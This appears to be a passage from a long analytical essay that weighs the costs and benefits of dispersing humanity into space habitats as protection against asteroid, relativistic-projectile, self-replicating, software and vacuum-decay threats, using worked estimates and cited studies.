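Branwen starts from the early Cold War, when some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had many nuclear weapons. A first strike was tempting under four conditions: the attacker could strike everywhere at once, each blow was devastating, the victim could not block the attack, and the warning came too late for retaliation. Branwen argues that space meets all four conditions even more fully. An attacker can approach from any angle, an asteroid can do more damage than any bomb, nobody can stop a moon moving near the speed of light, and news of its launch would arrive only shortly before the moon itself.

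In the Cold War, the threat of retaliation eventually made a first strike unattractive. Branwen suggests ways to copy this in space, such as a hidden fleet that sets off for revenge if its home stops broadcasting. But it would be hard to know whom to punish. Investigators can trace a nuclear bomb by its isotopes, but an attacker could use an asteroid from the victim's own outer system, or steal one from a third party.

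The weakest part of the argument concerns interception. Branwen lists the planet's advantages but argues that an asteroid has them too, on a smaller scale. Its builders can bury lasers in it, cool them with its rock and shoot down whatever the planet sends. The asteroid can succeed even if it loses every exchange, since it only has to last until impact. Branwen says it is unclear which side would have the advantage, then assumes the attacker would, out of pessimism about the alternative. The conclusion that defence is pointless depends on that assumption.

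The assumption looks doubtful for slow asteroids. Suppose the planet's laser has a range of 100 million kilometres and the asteroid's smaller one has a range of 10 million. At 20 kilometres per second, the asteroid would spend 52 days within reach of the planet's laser before it could fire back, compared with less than six minutes at nine-tenths of the speed of light.

Stealth is also harder than Branwen suggests. To drop a body with the mass of Halley's Comet to Earth's orbit from a circular orbit at 40 AU, an attacker would need to change its velocity by about 3.7 kilometres per second. Ion engines that did this over ten years would need about 36 terawatts, nearly twice humanity's present energy use. If a thousandth of that escaped as heat, the engines would give off 360 times as much heat as the 10,000-person habitat in the earlier example. The comet would then take 46 years to arrive.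 Branwen's reasoning is much stronger for relativistic projectiles, provided somebody can supply the energy to launch a heavy one.

### Nudging a projectile off course

Wiblin's account of the war between two galaxies relies on interception taking few resources. The attacker has to supply all of the projectile's enormous energy, while the defender only has to blind its sensors and push it slightly to one side.

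The 2,600-tonne projectile that matches the energy of the Chicxulub impact travels at nine-tenths of the speed of light. If observers on Earth first see it by light that left it one light-day away, it will have covered most of that distance when the light arrives, and a laser beam fired immediately will reach it only 84 minutes before impact. To miss Earth, it has to shift by Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, in that time, which takes a sideways speed of 1.3 kilometres per second. Because of relativity, the change in sideways speed measured on board has to be 2.3 times as large.

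A laser pushes an object by boiling off its surface. If each joule delivers a push of 5 × 10⁻⁵ newton-seconds, which is plausible, the deflection takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 36 kilotons of TNT. That is one two-billionth of the launch energy, which seems to prove Wiblin's point.

However, this assumes that every joule hits a target less than ten metres across. The defenders' information is about 25 hours old when their beam arrives. If the projectile has changed its velocity by 1 metre per second in that time, it could be anywhere in a circle 40 kilometres in radius. Covering the whole circle raises the energy needed to about 1.3 × 10²² joules, a twentieth of the launch energy. If the projectile can manage 5 metres per second, the defenders would use more energy than the attacker did. They could save energy by waiting until it was closer, but would then need far more power and have only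 minutes to use it. A laser on Earth also pushes the projectile mostly backwards, so defenders would want lasers off to the side of its path.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* raises a different objection, that deflecting a projectile takes far more than a nudge. It calculates that shifting a million-tonne projectile one light-hour away by 100 kilometres requires a sideways speed of 25 metres per second and about 10²⁰ joules. But launching that projectile would take about a million times as much energy. The critique also allows 4,000 seconds for the push, which is the projectile's full flight time, but defenders at the target would have only about 210 seconds after their beam reached it.

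Outposts far from the planet would help more than bigger lasers, because they could see and hit a passing projectile with little delay. They could also scatter dust in its path, which Wiblin suggests as a way to slow projectiles and make them visible. A gram of dust would hit this projectile with the energy of a 28-kiloton bomb, and about 5.5 tonnes spread over a circle 10 kilometres in radius would put a gram in its path. The pieces of a shattered projectile would keep coming, as Branwen objects, but they would also spread out, so much of the debris could miss Earth if the dust hit the projectile half a light-hour away.

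All of this is easier for a habitat than for a planet. Defenders have to deflect a projectile by only a few kilometres to make it miss a habitat, and if they blind it, the habitat can move out of its way. A blinded projectile will still hit a planet, because its builders knew where the planet would be.

### Pushing an asteroid back

Defenders have more time against an asteroid. People have worried since the 1960s that anyone able to push an asteroid or comet away from Earth could also push one towards it. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, a post by the charity Founders Pledge about these small solar system bodies (SSSBs), argues that a defender could push the object away again. The defender only has to make it miss Earth, which is easier than aiming it at such a small target. The attacker would also have spent years of effort on a weapon that works only once.

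The size of this advantage depends on how much the attacker had to change the orbit. Earth's gravity increases its effective radius as a target to about 8,000 kilometres for an asteroid approaching at 15 kilometres per second. If the asteroid would have missed Earth by 5 million kilometres, the attacker pushed it 20 years before impact, and the defender responds with one year left, the defender needs about a thirtieth of the attacker's push, ignoring the finer effects of orbits. If the asteroid would have missed by 100,000 kilometres, the defender needs 1.6 times the attacker's push. A patient attacker would therefore look for an asteroid that was already going to pass close to Earth.

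In 2022, NASA crashed its DART probe into the small asteroid moon Dimorphos and showed that a spacecraft can push an asteroid. *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact* (2026) finds that rock thrown off by the crash raised the push to about 2.1 times the probe's momentum. With ten years of warning, it would take about 95 such probes to deflect a 300-metre asteroid and 3.5 million to deflect one 10 kilometres across.

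Too hard a push could break the asteroid up. *Momentum transfer coefficient constraints for the 2024 PDC25 Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Scenario* (2025) puts the usual danger level at a velocity change of 10% of the asteroid's escape velocity. A single push below that level would take about 16 years to move a 300-metre asteroid clear of Earth, but only about six months for a 10-kilometre one, which holds together better. The Founders Pledge post admits that an attacker could break up the asteroid on purpose, leaving the defender with many pieces to deflect.

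The warning may be much shorter than these examples assume. For natural objects 50 to 140 metres across, *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (2026) predicts a median warning of 106 days. Objects this size are too small to be planet-scale weapons, and astronomers already track most of the large ones, but an attacker could choose a route that is hard to watch. *3.5-meter Segmented-Mirror Robotic Space Telescope Mission White Paper IV. Key Scientific Mission* (2026) points out that a telescope that must avoid looking near the Sun cannot guarantee any warning. The object that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 came from within 15 degrees of the Sun.

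### Do attackers have a built-in advantage in space?

Military writers disagree about whether defenders have the advantage in space. Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian strategist, considered defence the stronger form of war, and an article in The Space Review recommends that view as a basis for space strategy. Kleitz's *In Defense of Space Offense* (2025) argues that it doesn't apply there. On Earth, defenders gain from nearby supplies, hiding places and fortifications, and attackers lose strength as they advance. Space is transparent and remote, so these effects mostly disappear and the side that keeps the initiative has the advantage. Kleitz recommends a "parallel offensive", in which the defender immediately counterattacks. An offensive advantage makes striking first more tempting, but Kleitz thinks deterrence and arms control can still prevent war.

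Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, also thinks attackers have the advantage, but expects investment in defensive technology and doctrine to offset it. Townsend (2020) expects the balance to tilt towards defence as countries launch more satellite constellations.

These writers are mainly concerned with military operations near Earth, where light lag is negligible. If Kleitz is right, free-flying habitats are also worse off than planets, because a planet still has supplies, fortifications and somewhere to hide, and lacks only the ability to move. The parallel offensive would be little use against a distant attacker, since a counterattack might take years to arrive and, as Branwen notes, the defenders may not know whom to attack.

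### A defended planet with reserves

Defence and dispersal can also work together. The MX shelter plan had an optional short-range missile defence called LoAD. GAO describes one defence unit for each missile, and so for each cluster of 23 shelters. Suppose each unit could reliably stop one warhead. The attacker wouldn't know which shelter in a cluster the unit was protecting, so it would have to aim two warheads at every shelter, or 9,200 in all instead of 4,600. Each interception would therefore force the attacker to use 23 extra warheads. In *Potential of LoAD Ballistic Missile Defense System* (1980), GAO considered this an economical way to protect the missiles if the system could be made to work, but the Reagan administration cancelled it.

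*Separation in homogeneous systems with independent identical elements* studies the same idea mathematically, with a defender who protects only some sites and an attacker who doesn't know which. In *Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems*, Levitin and Hausken (2008) model how a defender should divide a budget between building more sites and protecting them. Suppose the attacker and defender each have 100 units, each site takes 1 unit to build, and the defender spends the rest on protection. Both spread their effort evenly across the sites, and the chance of losing a site is the attacker's spending on it divided by their combined spending there.

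| Sites | Expected share lost | Chance of losing every site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 51% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 53% | 0.16% |
| 50 | 67% | one in 600 million |

The first few extra sites greatly reduce the risk of extinction but hardly affect expected deaths. Later sites divert money from protection, which increases expected deaths.

This favours keeping most people on a well-defended planet and a small share in reserves. Suppose 1% of eight billion people live in 8,000 habitats, which stop half of the weapons aimed at them, while Earth stops 99.9%. If an attacker sends all 1,000 of its weapons at Earth, there is a 63% chance that everyone there dies, but the 80 million people in the habitats survive. If it sends half of them at the habitats instead, about 2.5 million people there die, and the chance that everyone on Earth dies falls to 39%.

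The reserves would do more harm than good to people on Earth if they took resources from its defence. If the share of weapons getting through Earth's defences rose from 0.1% to 0.15%, its chance of surviving 1,000 weapons would fall to 22%, and expected deaths would rise by more than a billion. It would therefore make sense to keep most of the interceptors at Earth, which can't move or hide, and to protect the reserves mainly by moving and hiding them. Some of the reserves could also carry telescopes to watch approaches that can't be seen from Earth, including from the direction of the Sun.

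## What dispersed settlement costs

Keeping even 1% of humanity in reserve means housing 80 million people in places without air. Much of the cost comes from leaving Earth, so people in one large space city would pay it too, but dispersed settlers would also pay the added cost of living far apart.

### Walls and shielding

Suppose builders divide one spherical habitat of radius R into n equal spheres with the same total volume. Each small sphere has a radius of R/∛n, so their combined wall area is

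n × 4π(R/∛n)² = ∛n × 4πR²

A thousand small habitats have ten times the wall area of one large habitat with the same total volume, and 800,000 have 93 times as much. Habitats of any size need the same thickness of rock to stop cosmic rays, so the mass of shielding rises in proportion to wall area.

The hull that holds in the air is an exception. Dividing the same volume among smaller spheres adds surface area, but each sphere can hold the same pressure with a thinner wall, so the total mass of the walls stays the same. Turyshev gets the same result for cylinders, with a steel one needing about 7.8 kilograms of wall per cubic metre of air whatever its radius, though extra ends and joints add to that.

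### Tonnes per person

NASA's 1975 study of space colonies proposed a ring-shaped habitat for 10,000 people. Its aluminium structure would weigh 150,000 tonnes, its air 44,000 tonnes and its shield 9.9 million tonnes. Together these come to about 1,010 tonnes per person, 98% of it shielding.

The study also describes a cylinder for 820,000 people. With a shield as thick as the ring's, it would need about 400 tonnes of material per person. The study lists a much lighter shield for the cylinder, but that figure doesn't match its surface area. The cylinder has over three times as much structure per person as the ring, because it encloses so much unused space, but the reduction in shielding per person is far larger. Housing the same people in 82 rings would take two and a half times as much material.

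Habitats could be lighter if residents accepted less comfort. With a faster spin, slightly weaker gravity, less floor space and farms outside the shield, a sphere for 10,000 people would need about 340 tonnes per person. On Mars, Turyshev allows 30 tonnes of hardware per resident and 157 tonnes of local soil and rock as cover. The Mars figure is lower partly because the planet blocks radiation from below and the cover protects only 25 square metres per person. Covering the crops as well would raise it to 472 tonnes.

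Enough raw material exists to build habitats for eight billion people, but moving it is harder. At NASA's rate, the habitats would take about 8 trillion tonnes, the mass of a rocky asteroid 18 kilometres across. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* puts the energy needed to lift a kilogram away for good at 3 million joules from the Moon, 63 million from Earth and almost nothing from an asteroid. Lifting the material off the Moon would take about 40 years of humanity's present energy use. Lifting the eight billion people off Earth would take 18 days' worth, if rockets wasted nothing.

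A 1976 MIT design study, published by the Space Studies Institute, found that using more lunar material hardly raised the total cost unless it required a second launcher on the Moon or a longer construction period. Ten times as much shielding would probably require one or the other.

The NASA ring is also ten times as heavy as the million-tonne habitat in the earlier examples, so changing its velocity by 1 metre per second would take about 340 tonnes of ion-engine propellant. Smelting its aluminium would take roughly 7.5 × 10¹⁵ joules, nearly twice the energy of the one-megaton shot assumed to destroy it. This habitat would therefore take more energy to build than to destroy, unless the attacker's launcher wasted almost half of its energy.

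### Dense cities and distant suppliers

Economists who compare cities usually find that output per worker rises by 3% to 8% each time a city's population or density doubles. Employers in a big city can find the specialists they need, firms share suppliers, and people learn from others in the same trade. Going from a city of 10 million to a habitat of 10,000 means halving the population about ten times, which would lower output per worker by 26% to 54% if the pattern held.

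That estimate extrapolates far beyond the evidence. Productive people tend to move to big cities, so city size itself may explain less of the difference in productivity. But a small town on Earth, unlike an isolated habitat, can get parts from a city the next day, so the loss from isolation could easily be larger than the estimate implies.

NASA's designers chose a population of 10,000 for their space colony. They called the number rather arbitrary and knew that productive urban centres usually have some hundreds of thousands of people. They also expected 61% of the colony's workers to produce goods for export. A habitat that had to hide, or to survive without its neighbours, could not rely on that much trade. It would at least have to grow its own food. Importing food from Earth would have cost NASA's colony about $7 billion a year in 1970s prices, or $700,000 per resident.

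Distance also makes repairs much slower. In one of Turyshev's examples, better diagnosis cuts the time to find a fault from eight hours to one, and the whole repair from 18 hours to 11. If the spare part takes 30 days to arrive, the same improvement only cuts the repair from 738 hours to 731. A repair service also needs enough customers within reach. A service that costs $100 million to set up and $2 million a year to run needs about 29 customers to break even if each repair saves an $8 million replacement, and about 234 if each repair saves only $2 million.

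Habitats on different orbits drift apart. If one is 340,000 kilometres farther from the Sun than another, it falls about 3.2 million kilometres further behind each year, and after roughly 150 years the two are on opposite sides of the Sun. Habitats that share an orbit keep the same neighbours but have less room to spread out.

### Waiting for an answer

The philosopher Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, puts Mars 34.8 million miles from Earth at its close approach in 2003 and about 140 million miles away on average. Those distances, together with the earlier example of a swarm between the orbits of Earth and Mars, give these delays:

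| Between | Signal there and back | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Earth and the Moon | 2.6 seconds | remote surgery and other fast remote control |
| Earth and Mars, 2003 approach | 6 minutes | conversation, and steering a moving machine |
| Earth and Mars, average | 25 minutes | advice during most emergencies |
| Opposite edges of the swarm | 50 minutes | any negotiation that needs several replies an hour |

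An emergency in a habitat can leave too little time for outside help, so the people inside or their machines have to handle it alone. Turyshev calculates that a 1,000-cubic-metre compartment with a 100-square-centimetre hole loses a fifth of its air pressure in two to three minutes.

Computers that must work together lose even more. A signal takes about a millionth of a second to cross a data centre and return, but 2.3 seconds to make the round trip between habitats 340,000 kilometres apart. If a calculation has a million steps and each depends on an answer from the other side, the waiting adds up to about one second in the data centre and 26 days between the habitats. Jobs that split into independent parts, such as testing thousands of designs, are hardly affected. But the processors that train a large AI model have to exchange results constantly, so they would probably all have to be in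 one habitat, which would be an unusually valuable target.

### Power away from a star

Freeman Dyson suggested judging habitats by their total mass divided by the energy available to them, with lower being better, according to Centauri Dreams' *Building the Bowl of Heaven* (2014). Habitats do much better than Earth on this measure. NASA's ring, with 10 kilowatts for each resident, would have about 100 kilograms per watt, while Earth has about 35 million kilograms for every watt of sunlight that reaches it.

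A habitat loses this advantage as it moves away from its star, because sunlight weakens with the square of the distance. Each square metre receives 43% as much sunlight at Mars as at Earth, 3.7% as much at Jupiter and 1.1% at Saturn. Turyshev's settlement of 1,000 people who make their own equipment would need about 1.3 square kilometres of solar collectors near Jupiter and 4.3 near Saturn. The same calculation gives 0.05 square kilometres at Earth's distance and 43 at Neptune's. Habitats would have to spread out to 130 AU for a star-powered beam to take a century to sweep them all, and those at the edge would need about 800 square kilometres of collectors per 1,000 people.

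Nuclear reactors work without sunlight but give off more heat. The fission plant in Turyshev's model produces 95.5 megawatts of heat to supply 19.5 megawatts of electricity. That is 96 kilowatts of heat per resident, nearly ten times the figure used earlier to estimate how visible a habitat would be. A telescope could detect such a habitat from about three times as far away if the radiators were at the same temperature.

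Wiblin concedes that scattered habitats burning hydrogen taken from stars would be "somewhat less energy efficient" than collectors around those stars. Extracting the fuel accounts for little of the loss, since lifting a kilogram of hydrogen out of the Sun takes about 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules, only 0.03% of what fusing it releases. Most of the loss would occur in the reactors. Fusing ordinary hydrogen in them would also be very difficult, because it fuses extremely slowly even in the Sun's core, so engineers working on fusion mostly use heavier forms of hydrogen that are much scarcer.

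Scattering the Sun's hydrogen might still yield more energy in the very long run, because the Sun will fuse only about a tenth of it before swelling into a red giant, and reactors could in principle use much more. Wiblin also says that each habitat could easily carry fuel for billions of years. A habitat producing 100 megawatts of heat needs only about 5 kilograms of hydrogen a year, but a billion years' supply weighs 5 million tonnes. Carrying it would make a million-tonne habitat six times as heavy and harder to move.

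### Living in a sealed habitat

Nobody has kept people alive for long in a fully closed system. In 1991, eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a large greenhouse in Arizona. Over 16 months, the oxygen in their air fell from 21% to about 14%, and the managers had to pump in more. Machines that recycle air and water also need spare capacity. If a wastewater plant breaks down for ten days in every 35, it has to run at 1.4 times the normal rate for the other 25. Turyshev points out that larger tanks can't make up for a plant that is too slow.

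The medical evidence comes mostly from short stays and from animals. Turyshev cites a study in which nine of 17 astronauts had not fully regained the bone density in their shins a year after returning to Earth. In one experiment, mice kept their muscle function at two-thirds of Earth's gravity but only partly at one-third, which is close to Mars's 38%. Female mice that had spent 42 days in orbit could still become pregnant, but their daughters had fewer litters and pups.

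Free-flying habitats, even small ones, can avoid low gravity by spinning. At two turns a minute, a radius of 224 metres gives Earth's gravity. Turyshev calculates that the supports joining two 100-tonne modules on opposite sides of such a circle would weigh less than 2 tonnes, before allowing for joints and safety margins. Nobody knows whether people could comfortably spend their whole lives in a spinning habitat. Radiation also limits time outdoors, and someone on Mars could spend only about 45 minutes a day outside the shielding without exceeding the yearly dose Turyshev uses for design.

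Small habitats may also feel cramped. NASA's designers could have halved the structure's weight by replacing the ring with 25 pairs of small spheres, but the longest view inside would have shrunk from 640 metres to 130, and they rejected such designs as oppressive. National Space Society's *Human Needs in Space*, an earlier chapter of the same study, notes that less Earthlike conditions would save much structural mass, but the designers mostly kept conditions close to Earth's because nobody knew how large departures would affect people's health.

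Small habitats would also limit social life. A stable population of 10,000 with a life expectancy of 75 has only about 130 people of each age. Residents who wanted a different partner, school or employer might have to move to another habitat, perhaps on a voyage of several months.

Residents would depend on whoever ran the air supply, who could threaten to cut it off, a power no government on Earth has over a city. Separate air plants in each compartment, which a habitat needs anyway for safety, would weaken that threat if different people controlled them. Gottlieb thinks that strict policing may be normal inside early settlements, and cites several writers who expect some loss of individual freedom. Dispersal gives dissidents more places to go, but people in a hidden habitat that few ships visit may have no way to leave.

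No habitat could replace Earth's living environment. NASA's ring gives each resident 67 square metres of floor, including farmland, while Earth has about 18,600 square metres of land per person. At 67 square metres each, eight billion people would have a total area slightly smaller than France. They could take crops, pets and some wild plants and animals with them, but oceans, large forests and migrating herds would stay on Earth, where a planet-scale weapon could still destroy them.

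### How long a migration would take

Turyshev calculates that settling a million people in a century, with all their equipment imported, would require 30 million tonnes of hardware in place by the end and another 75.5 million tonnes along the way to replace what wore out. In the final year, 100 passenger flights with 100 seats each would be enough, but supplying the settlers would take 18,100 cargo deliveries of 100 tonnes each. Gottlieb cites an estimate that a Mars settlement could not grow enough food for a million people in less than 100 years.

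Suppose the first million do take a century, and that the settlements' capacity then grows at a steady rate:

| Growth per year | Further time to reach 80 million | Further time to reach 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 220 years | 340 years |
| 5% | 90 years | 140 years |
| 10% | 46 years | 70 years |

At these rates, building up a reserve of 1% of today's population would take about 150 to 320 years, and moving a tenth of humanity about 170 to 440 years. Births alone could hardly sustain even 2% growth, so the faster rates depend on steady migration as well as rapid construction.

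The price is just as uncertain. Turyshev uses delivery prices of $100 and $1,000 a kilogram as test values. Delivering each settler's share of the hardware would then cost $3 million or $30 million. At the lower price, delivery for 80 million people would cost $240 trillion, about two years of world economic output. The 1946 plan to disperse American cities would have cost nearly a year of US output.

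### What machines could make cheaper

Self-replicating machines could greatly reduce construction costs. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* describes hypothetical mining drones that start by producing 1 tonne a year and double their output every year, and calculates that they could build a structure of 6 × 10¹⁸ kilograms in 50 years. At that rate, the drones could build NASA-style habitats for all eight billion people in about 43 years. If their output doubled only every ten years, this would take almost 400 years.

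Wear also limits how much hardware a settlement can accumulate. In Turyshev's model, about 5% of a settlement's hardware wears out each year. A factory that makes 1,000 tonnes a year can never build up the 30,000 tonnes that 1,000 residents need, because once the settlement has about 19,900 tonnes, the factory's whole output goes to replacements. A factory that makes 3,000 tonnes a year reaches 30,000 tonnes in 13 years.

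AI systems that supplied missing expertise would make up for some of what people lose by leaving dense cities, but residents would still have to wait for delivery of any components they couldn't make themselves.

Automation can help people cope with the extra wall area, weaker sunlight and light lag, but it can't remove them, because they follow from geometry and physics. Faster machines would make light lag a greater hindrance. To an AI system that worked a thousand times as fast as a person, a 25-minute wait for a reply from Mars would be like 17 days to a person.

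### Dispersal as insurance

A reserve resembles an insurance policy that people on Earth pay for every year. Let C be its yearly cost, p the yearly probability of an attack that kills everyone on Earth, q the chance that the reserve survives the attack, and V the value of what it saves. The reserve is worth paying for if

p > C / (qV)

The table measures C and V in years of world output and sets q at 90%. It values each life at $1.5 million, so everyone alive today is worth about 100 years of output and the 80 million people in the reserve are worth about one year. The last column uses an estimate of at least 10¹⁵ future people, reported by Gottlieb, which assumes civilization has only a 1% chance of lasting a billion years.

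| Yearly cost as a share of world output | Counting only people in the reserve | Valuing human survival at ten times all present lives | Counting 10¹⁵ future people equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 900 | 1 in 900,000 | 1 in 11 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 90 | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| 10% | 1 in 9 | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 110 million |

Importing replacement equipment for 80 million people at $100 a kilogram would alone cost about 10% of world output, so the first two rows assume the settlers make most of this equipment themselves. An attacker who also tried to find and destroy the reserve would lower q, and halving q doubles every probability in the table.

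The answer depends far more on ethics than on engineering. Some philosophers think that failing to create people who would have had happy lives is no loss, so they would put little weight on the last column. Gottlieb finds the strict form of that view implausible. But the last column would justify almost any precaution against extinction, so it cannot show that this one deserves the money.

Gottlieb considers the objection that a fixed budget for reducing such risks might do more good elsewhere. One of Gottlieb's replies is that launches are getting cheaper, and that SpaceX's Falcon 9 has cut their cost by a factor of 20. Turyshev cites a NASA analysis that found a similar improvement in nominal cost per kilogram, but only a fourfold one for trips to the International Space Station once the capsule was included. Launches are also only part of a project's cost. If they make up a fifth of it,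 making them ten times cheaper lowers the total by only 18%.

Gottlieb also replies, borrowing a point from Toby Ord, that space settlement inspires people and so may attract money that would never have gone to other safety work. That is plausible for a first outpost but much less so for a programme that takes 10% of world output, because it would have to compete with all other spending.

Gottlieb also notes that people could wait until settlement is cheaper. If the reserve would cost two years of output to build and that price fell by 3% a year, waiting one year would save about 0.06 years of output. With human survival valued as in the third column, waiting would be worth it if the yearly chance of an attack was below about one in 15,000.

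The objection is strongest for anyone who mainly wants to protect people now alive. A reserve that holds 1% of the population and has a 90% chance of surviving an attack saves, on average, 0.9% of humanity. Prevention funded with the same money would save as many lives if it stopped 0.9% of attacks, but it would have to stop 90% to do as much for the survival of the species.

Prevention is mainly an option against human attackers, because governments can inspect launchers, watch for diverted asteroids and negotiate. They cannot influence a civilization hundreds of light-years away, so against that threat the money would have to go to active defence or refuges.

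## Weapons that spread by themselves, and settlements that become attackers

A reserve in space is worth its cost only if an attack that kills everyone on Earth doesn't also reach the reserve. The fifth premise of the case for dispersal is that no attack reaches everyone. That premise could fail if some weapons spread between settlements without further effort from the attacker, or if the settlements themselves produce attackers.

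### Machines that copy themselves

An attacker with ordinary weapons pays for every shot, so doubling the number of habitats roughly doubles the bill. With a self-replicating weapon, the attacker pays only for the first machine, and local rock and sunlight supply the rest. If the number of machines doubles in a time T, producing N of them takes

t = T × log₂N

An attacker starting with one self-copying machine would need about 20 doublings to have one for each of the 800,000 habitats in the earlier example, or 20 years if the machines double every year. Building another 800,000 habitats would delay the attacker by one more year.

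Self-replication also shifts the cost-exchange ratio sharply in the attacker's favor. If the first machine cost 1 million units and its descendants destroyed all 800,000 habitats, each costing 1,000 units, the attacker would have spent one eight-hundredth of what the defenders lost.

Defenders can use the same technology, and they may start with far more of it. If both sides double at the same rate, a defender with 1,000 times as many machines keeps that lead while both have room to grow. Even if the attacker doubles every year and the defender only every 1.1 years, the attacker needs about 110 years to catch up. The attacker would run out of material first, because 1 tonne of machines that doubled every year would match the mass of the asteroid belt in 61 years.

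The lead is useful only if the defenders notice the attack in time. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias argues that they would, because machines that build copies of themselves give off heat. If each machine weighed a tonne and took 20 million joules per kilogram to build, the same as steel, the swarm would reach about 158,000 machines in its eighteenth year and give off 100 megawatts, as much as a habitat of 10,000 people. The defenders would then have a little over two years before there was one machine for each habitat. If complex machines took ten times as much energy as steel, the defenders would have nearly six years.

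The same commenter expects defenders to gain from any delay, since they can rebuild near home faster than the attacker can send reinforcements. This argument is persuasive for machines that have to come close to their targets.

### Probes that build star-powered lasers

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross has described replicators that could attack from a distance. In the scenario, which The Week's *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick* summarizes, somebody builds a probe that can refuel, repair and copy itself. When the probe reaches a planetary system, it takes the planets apart and turns them into a cloud of solar-powered computers that captures all of the star's light. The computers then search nearby stars for signs of life, such as oxygen or artificial radio signals. If they find any, they fire an array of lasers powered by the whole star.

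Stross thinks that one such probe could leave the galaxy without spacefaring civilizations for as long as suitable stars remain. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cover the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years.

The Week gives the lasers a plausible range of hundreds of light-years. A Sun-like star's output would be lethal even when spread over a circle 3.5 million kilometres in radius. To keep the beam that narrow at 300 light-years, diffraction requires a transmitter only about a kilometre across, though it would have to be vastly larger to handle the power. Dodging would hardly help. In the 600 years before the beam arrived, a velocity change of 1 metre per second could move a habitat in open space 19 million kilometres, but the beam could cover every position within that distance in about 50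 minutes. Replicators would also supply the power that area fire otherwise lacks. In a century, a thousand captured stars could sweep a region about 4,100 AU in radius, compared with 130 AU for one.

The economist Robin Hanson, who writes Overcoming Bias, doubts that such a situation would last, because probes that only wait and shoot would eventually lose to probes that switched to rapid growth once they controlled a large enough volume. But Hanson was trying to explain why the sky looks empty, and his argument is less reassuring for anyone within range of the probes.

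Lukas Finnveden, commenting on an essay about these risks, objects that Stross's probes kill civilizations that don't yet have advanced technology, whereas an established civilization could watch for hostile construction and destroy it early. Millidge also thinks established civilizations could suppress replicators. But defenders would have to watch several hundred thousand stars to cover the space within 300 light-years of the Sun, and from Earth they would see a project at the edge of that region 300 years late.

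Defensive replicators could stop self-spreading weapons by occupying the stars first. They would then be everywhere, so a fault in them could be as dangerous as the weapons. Even a harmless design might become dangerous if its copies changed over many generations, unless each machine checked its instructions for errors before building the next.

### Attacks through software, messages and trade

A message takes at most 25 minutes to cross the swarm between the orbits of Earth and Mars, and hostile software is very easy to copy. Distance therefore gives little protection, and the damage depends mostly on how many habitats share the same weakness. If the habitats ran five unrelated operating systems in equal numbers, a flaw in one system would expose 160,000 habitats. Software fixes also travel at the speed of light, so defenders who find a flaw first can warn everyone as quickly as an attacker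 could exploit it.

Routine updates are a more dangerous route because residents install them willingly. If 1% of habitats installed each update 30 days before the rest, they would reveal only the faults that appeared within those 30 days. Traded goods carry a similar risk, since a part with a hidden defect could reach hundreds of habitats before any copy of it failed. Biological attacks would probably spread less well. A months-long cargo voyage would act as a quarantine for most diseases, and no single disease is likely to infect everyone in a biologically very diverse population.

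Habitats that relied on copies of the same AI system would share its flaws. A hostile AI system could look for a different weakness in each habitat, so differences between habitats would slow it less than they would slow malware that can't adapt.

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that fanatics who want to spread an ideology between stars would find it much easier to send signals, or objects carrying data, than armies. He expects this to be far less destructive than war, and expects societies to become more resistant to harmful ideas, as computers do to viruses. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because protection against a new virus often arrives after it has infected some machines, and a habitat that lost its air supply might not recover.

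### Vacuum decay

Distance within a galaxy would not protect habitats from vacuum decay, the possible collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. *Destroying the universe* compares it to bubbles forming in a fizzy drink. A bubble releases energy in proportion to its volume, but creating its surface takes energy in proportion to its area. Small bubbles therefore collapse, while any bubble above a critical size keeps growing, and its wall soon moves at nearly the speed of light. The bubble would destroy everything it reached, almost without warning. It would cross a disc of habitats 130 AU in radius from edge to edge in about 36 hours.

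Nobody knows whether this can happen. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 105 physicists for estimates and received 20 replies. The average estimate of the chance that a lower-energy state exists was 45.6%, but seven physicists answered 70% or more, seven answered 10% or less, and six answered 50%, often to indicate that nobody can know.

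The survey then asked whether unlimited technology could trigger the decay if such a state exists. Eleven physicists said there was no chance, four of them because natural events would already have triggered it. Five put the chance at 90% or more, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow. The paper reports an average of 18.8%, which looks too low, since those five answers would bring the average of all 20 answers to at least 22.5%.

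*Destroying the universe* puts the overall chance that an advanced civilization could trigger vacuum decay at about 25%. The best-understood method would need less than a kilojoule of energy, but that energy would have to be concentrated in a precisely coordinated wave of Higgs particles, in a region far smaller than an atom. Unwanted particles from failed collisions would probably ruin the wave. Another method would use tiny black holes, but physicists disagree about whether it would work. Making them with existing techniques would require an accelerator almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way. Today's experiments are not a danger, because cosmic rays already cause collisions with about 50 times the energy of those in the largest collider.

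### Stone's argument

If an attack like this is possible, somebody still has to start it. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that settling other stars would make this almost certain. Stone, who also led the survey, relies on five premises:

1. Some attacks or accidents could destroy a civilization that spans a galaxy.
2. Any settled star system could eventually become able to cause one.
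3. Each system always has some chance of doing so, however small.
4. Light lag makes the systems too hard to govern together, so they act independently.
5. No defence can stop such an event once it has begun.

Therefore one of them will eventually destroy everybody. If each of n systems has a probability p of starting such an event in any year, the chance that at least one does so within t years is

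1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

The table shows the result if p is one in a billion.

| Settled systems | Within 1,000 years | Within 1 million years | Within 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | practically certain |
| 1 million | 63% | practically certain | practically certain |

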